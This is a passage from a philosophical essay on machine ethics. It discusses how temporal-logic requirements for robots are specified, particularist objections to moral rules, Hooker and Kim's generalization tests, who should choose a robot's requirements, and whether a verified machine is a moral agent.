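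The hospital robot has the same problem in temporal logic. Suppose φ is G¬collision and the robot has just knocked a patient over. Now φ is false whatever the robot does next, so it gives no reason to fetch a nurse instead of driving away. The designers could add G(collision → F nurse), which requires a nurse to come eventually after any collision. But G¬collision already implies this formula, because a run without a collision never triggers it, so checking the two together gives the same result as checking G¬collision alone. The designers have to check the second formula separately, using a model in which collisions can happen and a nurse can respond.

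A ranking of violations handles this case better. After the collision, every option contains the same violation at the top level, so the options are compared at a lower level, by whether the patient gets help. Rankings also cover cases where one duty overrides another, which standard deontic logic can't express. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* gives the example of someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch but has to rush a choking child to hospital. Most people can tell which duty matters more without a theory, but a program has to be given the order in advance.

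### Whether rules can capture morality

In the logical puzzles, people are assumed to know what they want to say and to lack only the right notation. The philosopher McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, denies that there is a complete set of rules to write down. He argues that however carefully people draw up a moral code, cases will turn up in which applying it mechanically seems wrong. They need not have changed their minds, because no general formula ever captured their view.

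McDowell uses kindness as an example. A kind person pays attention to other people's feelings, but sometimes one person's right to something matters more, even if respecting it will upset someone else. Being kind therefore also requires a sense of fairness and, by the same argument, every other virtue. McDowell thinks of virtue as a single ability to recognise what a situation requires, more like perception than like deduction from principles.

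He supports this with an argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein. Someone told to keep adding 2 writes 2, 4, 6 and so on correctly up to 1000, then continues with 1004 and 1008 and insists that this is the same rule. The numbers up to 1000 fit both this continuation and the expected one, so correct answers so far can't prove that a person has grasped a particular rule. Tests of a program also cover only finitely many cases, but engineers can partly answer this doubt by proving that a program which adds 2 will write 1002 after 1000. They can't prove in the same way that a program's rule for kindness will continue as people would want in cases nobody has considered.

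In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, Jonathan Dancy argues that morality doesn't depend on absolute or contributory principles. Under an absolute principle, every action of some kind is wrong. Under a contributory principle, which is weaker, a feature such as breaking a promise always counts against an action, though other features may outweigh it. Dancy thinks morality depends on neither because the same feature can count for an action in one case and against it in another. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red, but for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. Similarly, an action's being illegal is usually a reason against it, but may be a reason for it when someone wants to protest against an unjust law.

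This challenges the aircraft's ranking, which always counts damage to a power line against a plan. If the line had fallen on somebody, the plan's aim could be to break it. A defender of principles could reply that the damage still counts against the plan and that saving the person outweighs it. Both descriptions lead to the same choice, so this example doesn't show which is right. But the ranking works only if the designers have included the benefit of breaking the line, and the aircraft's principles list only harms.

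A better reply is that people can judge the situations in a finite model one by one. If a robot can meet only twenty situations, people can give it a table of verdicts, even if no principle connects them. McDowell and Dancy could accept such a table. But it soon becomes impractical as the number of features grows. More importantly, each entry describes a situation only by the features in the model, and the modeller may have left out the one that matters. People then have to build a complete model instead of writing complete rules, which is more manageable for a warehouse than for a family home.

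### Deriving rules from first principles

Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, take the opposite view. They derive rules for machines from the idea that reasons must be consistent, without relying on anyone's moral intuitions. An action always has reasons, so they write it as an *action plan* of the form "if these reasons apply, do this". A rational person who accepts certain reasons for an action must accept them for everyone. A plan is therefore ethical only if it passes this test:

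◇P(C(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x(C(x) ⇒ A(x))).

C stands for the reasons, A for the action and a for the agent. P means "it is physically possible that", and ◇ means "the agent can rationally believe that". In words, the agent must be able to rationally believe that the plan would still work if everyone with the same reasons followed it.

Suppose someone steals a watch because they want one and can get away with it. If everyone in that position did the same, the shop would lock up its watches and nobody could get away with it, so the plan fails the first test. Hooker and Kim add two more. A plan must not interfere with other people's ethical action plans without their informed consent, and it must produce at least as much expected benefit as any alternative that passes the first two tests.

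The result of the first test depends on how the agent describes its reasons. An ambulance driver who turns on the siren to reach a meeting with the boss might describe the plan so narrowly that it would rarely apply. Everyone could then follow it with no noticeable effect on the city. Hooker and Kim prevent this by requiring the most general description that is still true of the driver's reasoning. If the driver would also use the siren to collect the children on time, the real reason is that being on time is important, and the plan fails the test.

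They apply the tests to a case from Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, who built machines that learn principles from ethicists' verdicts. A patient refuses a medicine that would make them slightly more comfortable, and a machine has to decide whether to notify a supervisor. The Andersons score each option for avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy:

| Option | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
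|---|---|---|---|
| Notify | 0 | +1 | −2 |
| Don't notify | 0 | −1 | +2 |

Following two biomedical ethicists, they take "don't notify" as the correct answer. Hooker and Kim disagree. The patient may prefer that the supervisor not know, but a preference is not an action plan, so notifying the supervisor doesn't interfere with anything the patient plans to do. Since notifying brings some benefit, it is the better choice under their tests. They would require informed consent only if notifying led to something like a loss of privileges that the patient planned to use.

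Hooker and Kim have good reasons to distrust the scores. If a company could please 10,000 shareholders by having an innocent manager jailed, the score for violating the manager's autonomy would have to be −10,001 to prevent it, but with only one shareholder −2 would be enough. They also cite evidence that irrelevant details influence moral intuitions. But many people would think that reporting a harmless refusal against a patient's wishes shows too little respect for the patient. Hooker and Kim's definition of autonomy excludes this objection. In a case like this, which is the kind McDowell predicts, someone who finds the result wrong has a reason to reject the definition.

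Someone has to decide what counts as a benefit and which definition of autonomy to use, so Hooker and Kim overstate their case when they conclude that their method needs human judgement only in matters of fact. The programmer's reasons matter too, because Hooker and Kim regard the programmer as the agent and the machine as something that carries out the programmer's rules. Suppose two programmers each make a robot report refusals, one to keep patients comfortable and the other to help the hospital get rid of difficult patients. The first plan could pass the tests and the second fail, even though the robots run identical code and no search through their behaviour would reveal the difference.

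The disagreement with McDowell and Dancy is therefore narrower than it first appears. Hooker and Kim show that people can state some moral tests precisely enough to expose bad plans, such as the watch theft. A plan that passes these tests may still be unacceptable, and a particularist can use the tests to find objections without treating them as the whole of morality.

### Who chooses the requirement

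If neither logic nor agreement determines φ, someone has to choose it. Charisi and colleagues identify three possible sources. Regulators and standards bodies can set general requirements, designers can add stricter ones that don't contradict them, and users can add their own preferences within those limits. A model checker can help combine these requirements and preferences, for example by finding that a user's wish for privacy conflicts with a legal duty to report abuse, but it can't decide which should take priority.

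Ownership affects what people consider right. Charisi and colleagues cite a poll on whether a care robot should bring an alcoholic a drink, in which people's answers depended on who owned the robot. A user who bought the robot might expect it to obey, while a hospital that lent it might expect it to refuse. The same φ could therefore be acceptable in one home but not in another.

Governments have so far settled only some of these moral questions. Charisi and colleagues describe a German plan under which driverless cars would always damage property rather than injure people and would never classify people by characteristics such as age or size. The plan leaves other choices open, such as whether to swerve towards one person to avoid two. The British standard BS 8611 lists ethical issues for robot designers to consider but doesn't prescribe answers.

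The three groups also leave out people who don't own or use the robot and have no say in its design, but whom it might harm, such as a patient it could knock over in a hospital corridor. A regulator can represent these people, and so can a hospital that consults its patients before it approves φ. Without such representation, a proof may cover everyone's requirements except those of the people the robot puts at risk.

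### Whether a verified machine is a moral agent

A machine can satisfy a moral requirement on every run without being a moral agent. The philosopher Kenneth Himma, whose conditions Tolmeijer and colleagues set out, proposes that a moral agent has mental states that can lead to action, makes free choices, deliberates about what it ought to do, and understands moral rules and applies them correctly in standard cases. He adds that this requires consciousness. Checking the agreed scenarios provides evidence that a machine applies rules correctly, but not that it understands them, and even a robot that can only wait could pass.

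Belief-desire-intention agents come closer to moral agency, because they act on explicit beliefs and intentions. But an entry labelled "intention" in a program may be only data that affects what the program does next. Model checking cannot settle whether the entry amounts to a mental state, because it treats the entry the same way in either case. Charisi and colleagues suggest that moral agency may be a matter of degree, with no agreed scale yet.

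According to Tolmeijer and colleagues, Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders distinguish moral accountability from moral responsibility. An agent is morally *accountable* for something if the agent is its source and it can be morally good or bad. To be morally *responsible*, the agent must also have the right intentional states. A robot that knocks a patient over could then be accountable without being responsible, much as one might trace an injury to a dog without blaming the dog.

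Dennis and Fisher place responsibility for current machines on the people who develop or deploy them, because the machines can't decide for themselves what is right and wrong. A proof doesn't remove that responsibility. If the robot met every requirement and still frightened a patient into falling, investigators would ask who had approved a specification φ that covered only collisions. Charisi and colleagues expect legal liability to be divided among several parties, including manufacturers and operators.
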